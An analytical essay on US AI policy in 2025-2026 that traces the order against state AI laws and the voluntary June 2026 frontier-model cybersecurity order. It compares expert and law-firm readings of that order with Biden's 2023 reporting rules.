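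The administration wanted fewer state rules on AI. Its action plan proposed that agencies consider a state's AI regulation when deciding where to send federal money. CSET pointed out that this closely resembled a moratorium on state AI laws that Congress had recently dropped, and said it was unclear whether the new attempt would meet as much resistance. In December 2025, Trump signed an order against state AI laws.

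CSIS covered the December order in podcast episodes on a draft on 21 November, the president's announcement on 9 December and the signed text about a week later. In the last of these, the hosts spent about 20 minutes on how the order had changed since the draft and what legal and political challenges it would face. They ended by discussing what social media suggests about "the risks of failing to regulate AI", in the words of the Podfriend description. In its commentary on the repeal, by contrast, CSIS had worried mainly about burdens on companies.

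### The order of June 2026

Trump's own policy shifted in the spring of 2026. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that it said could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and gave only trusted partners access to it. OpenAI soon previewed a model with similar abilities. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, by Aalok Mehta and Lauryn Williams, describes what followed in Washington. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, suggested licensing AI models as the government licenses new medicines. The White House planned to sign a weaker, voluntary order on 21 May, but called off the ceremony at the last minute after technology executives objected.

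Trump signed a revised version on 2 June. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) gives its number as 14409. The part on frontier models works like this:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks.
2. The director of the NSA uses the tests to decide which models are "covered frontier models". The White House chief of staff also has a role in this.
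3. Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it. The draft had allowed 90.
4. Developers may also give selected operators of critical infrastructure early access, so that they can fix their systems before attackers get the model.

Officials had until 1 August to design the voluntary framework, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026).

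Summaries differ on when the 30 days end. Mehta and Williams of CSIS wrote that the government would see a model before its release to "other trusted partners", while CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2026) and several law firms describe a review before public release. The difference matters for a model like Mythos, which Anthropic gave to partners without releasing it to the public. If the review only had to come before public release, dozens of companies might already be using such a model when officials began to look at it.

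| | 2023 order | June 2026 order |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Compulsory | Voluntary |
| What the government gets | Reports on training, security and test results | Access to the model |
| Which models | Mainly those above 10^26 training operations | Those that pass a mark on classified cyber tests |
| When | From planning onward | Up to 30 days before release |
| Power to stop a release | None | None |

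### "Light-touch" or far-reaching?

Mehta and Williams called the order "light-touch" and doubted that it would change how developers dealt with the government. Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic had already agreed to let CAISI test their models for national security risks before release. The order mostly extended that practice to more agencies.

They also questioned the plan to have the Treasury lead a new clearinghouse for software flaws and only consult the Pentagon, Homeland Security and the national cyber director, who have most of the government's expertise. They thought politics might outweigh technical judgment because the chief of staff had a role in choosing models. Tessa Baker of CSET had raised a similar worry about the 2023 order's reports.

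Mehta and Williams's last complaint was about public opinion. They wrote that Americans overwhelmingly wanted the federal government to regulate AI, even if that slowed innovation. They thought the administration was hurting its own aims, because AI companies' high valuations depended on people adopting AI, and people who distrust it may not use it. They called the order "a tentative step in the right direction" and urged the White House to consider "regulatory steps" that better balanced the public's wishes against innovation.

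They did not name any such steps. They didn't ask for mandatory reports or tests, and they never mentioned the 2023 order, though it was the obvious comparison. They criticized weak regulation in general, so a reader can't tell whether they would have restored the old reporting duty.

The law firm Crowell & Moring did compare the June order with Biden's, and came to nearly the opposite view. Its *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls the June order the federal government's most far-reaching move into the AI market so far, exceeding Biden's in "breadth and reach". The firm's main reason was that Biden had asked only for information about models, while Trump asked developers to hand over the models themselves.

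That is a real difference, because a written report can only be as good as the tests a company chose to run, while an NSA team with access to the model can try things the company never thought of. But Crowell & Moring compared the texts of the two orders without comparing what each administration did. Under Biden, the AI Safety Institute had already tested unreleased models by voluntary agreement. Trump's framework was also entirely voluntary for developers, whereas the survey BIS sent out in January 2024 was compulsory.

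The June order also covers fewer dangers than the 2023 order, which covered biological weapons and self-replication as well. Because the June order's tests measure cyber ability, a model that could help design a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would apparently fall outside it.

Most other early readers saw a larger change than CSIS did. Cameron (2026) stated that view in the headline, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, and Ferren and Nguyen, in *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight*, saw a shift toward federal oversight. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) called the order voluntary in form but pointed to the "significant institutional architecture" it built. These readers were comparing the order with Trump's earlier policy, which differed considerably, while Mehta and Williams were comparing it with what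 they thought the public wanted.

In *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight, but Stopped at the Trailhead*, Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) stated an objection that CSIS had only hinted at, and argued that the order created the scaffolding for a workable system but failed to make it mandatory. The law firm Lathrop GPM, in *New Executive Order Signals Evolving Federal Approach to AI* (2026), treats the June order as building on the December order against state laws. If the administration succeeded in removing the state laws and kept its own framework voluntary, frontier developers would have few binding duties left in the United States.

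### What happened next

*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that the US government caused two of the most capable American models to go offline worldwide for 18 days in June. The June order gave officials no power to stop a release and expressly said it did not create a licensing system, so officials must have relied on some other power or on pressure.

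By October the administration had still not published its framework. Outsiders did not know which models it covered, who could see it, or whether a developer that joined could also share models with foreign governments. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described the result as a "de facto" licensing system. If that is right, CSIS's prediction that little would change in practice was wrong within months, though it was a sensible reading of the text in June.

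It also means that Washington ended up with something that is, in practice, stricter than the 2023 order and much less visible. Biden's thresholds and reporting questions were published in the Federal Register, where CSET, business lobbies and anyone else could argue about them, while the tests that now decide coverage are classified.

No CSET reaction to the June order has been found, nor has any later statement from either center on the framework or the June shutdown. CSET probably wrote something about the order, since its newsletter routinely covers orders like this one, but it doesn't seem to have published anything as pointed as the CSIS critique.

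### New authors and new evidence

Gregory Allen had been the main voice on AI at CSIS since 2022. He announced his departure in CSIS's *The Next Chapter of the AI Policy Podcast* on 16 April 2026, and Mehta, who had already succeeded him as director of the Wadhwani center, took over as host. Anthropic announced Mythos in the same month, so the staff and the evidence changed at about the same time. The center published its most critical article on Trump's AI policy about seven weeks later.

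New evidence of what AI models could do probably did more to change the minds of CSIS's researchers. Mehta and Williams traced the June order to Mythos, and people with no connection to CSIS changed their minds in the same weeks, including some in the White House, which had dismissed worries about AI safety as "hand-wringing".

There are also signs that CSIS's position was shifting before Allen left. The podcast's discussion of the risks of failing to regulate AI took place in December 2025, while he was the host. In February 2026, he interviewed two writers of the second International AI Safety Report, a review of research on the risks of advanced AI, on *The AI Policy Podcast*. Allen had also argued that public distrust will hold back adoption before Mehta, his successor, made the same argument, though Allen used it to support voluntary testing and Mehta used it to ask for regulation.

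The difference in authors may explain the sharper tone. Matt Pearl, who directs the program where Williams is deputy, had worried in January 2025 that vague rules about ideological bias would burden companies. Mehta and Williams complained that technology executives had an "astonishing sway" over the executive branch. But the two pieces were about different orders, and one article is not enough to show that the center changed its position, since its researchers write in their own names.

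At CSET, the timing suggests a simpler cause, which is that the White House had asked the center for recommendations. In its newsletter, CSET noted the end of the reporting duty in February 2025 without regret, and less than a month later it proposed new reporting procedures in its submission. Its staff had hardly changed in between, and no new model had transformed the debate.
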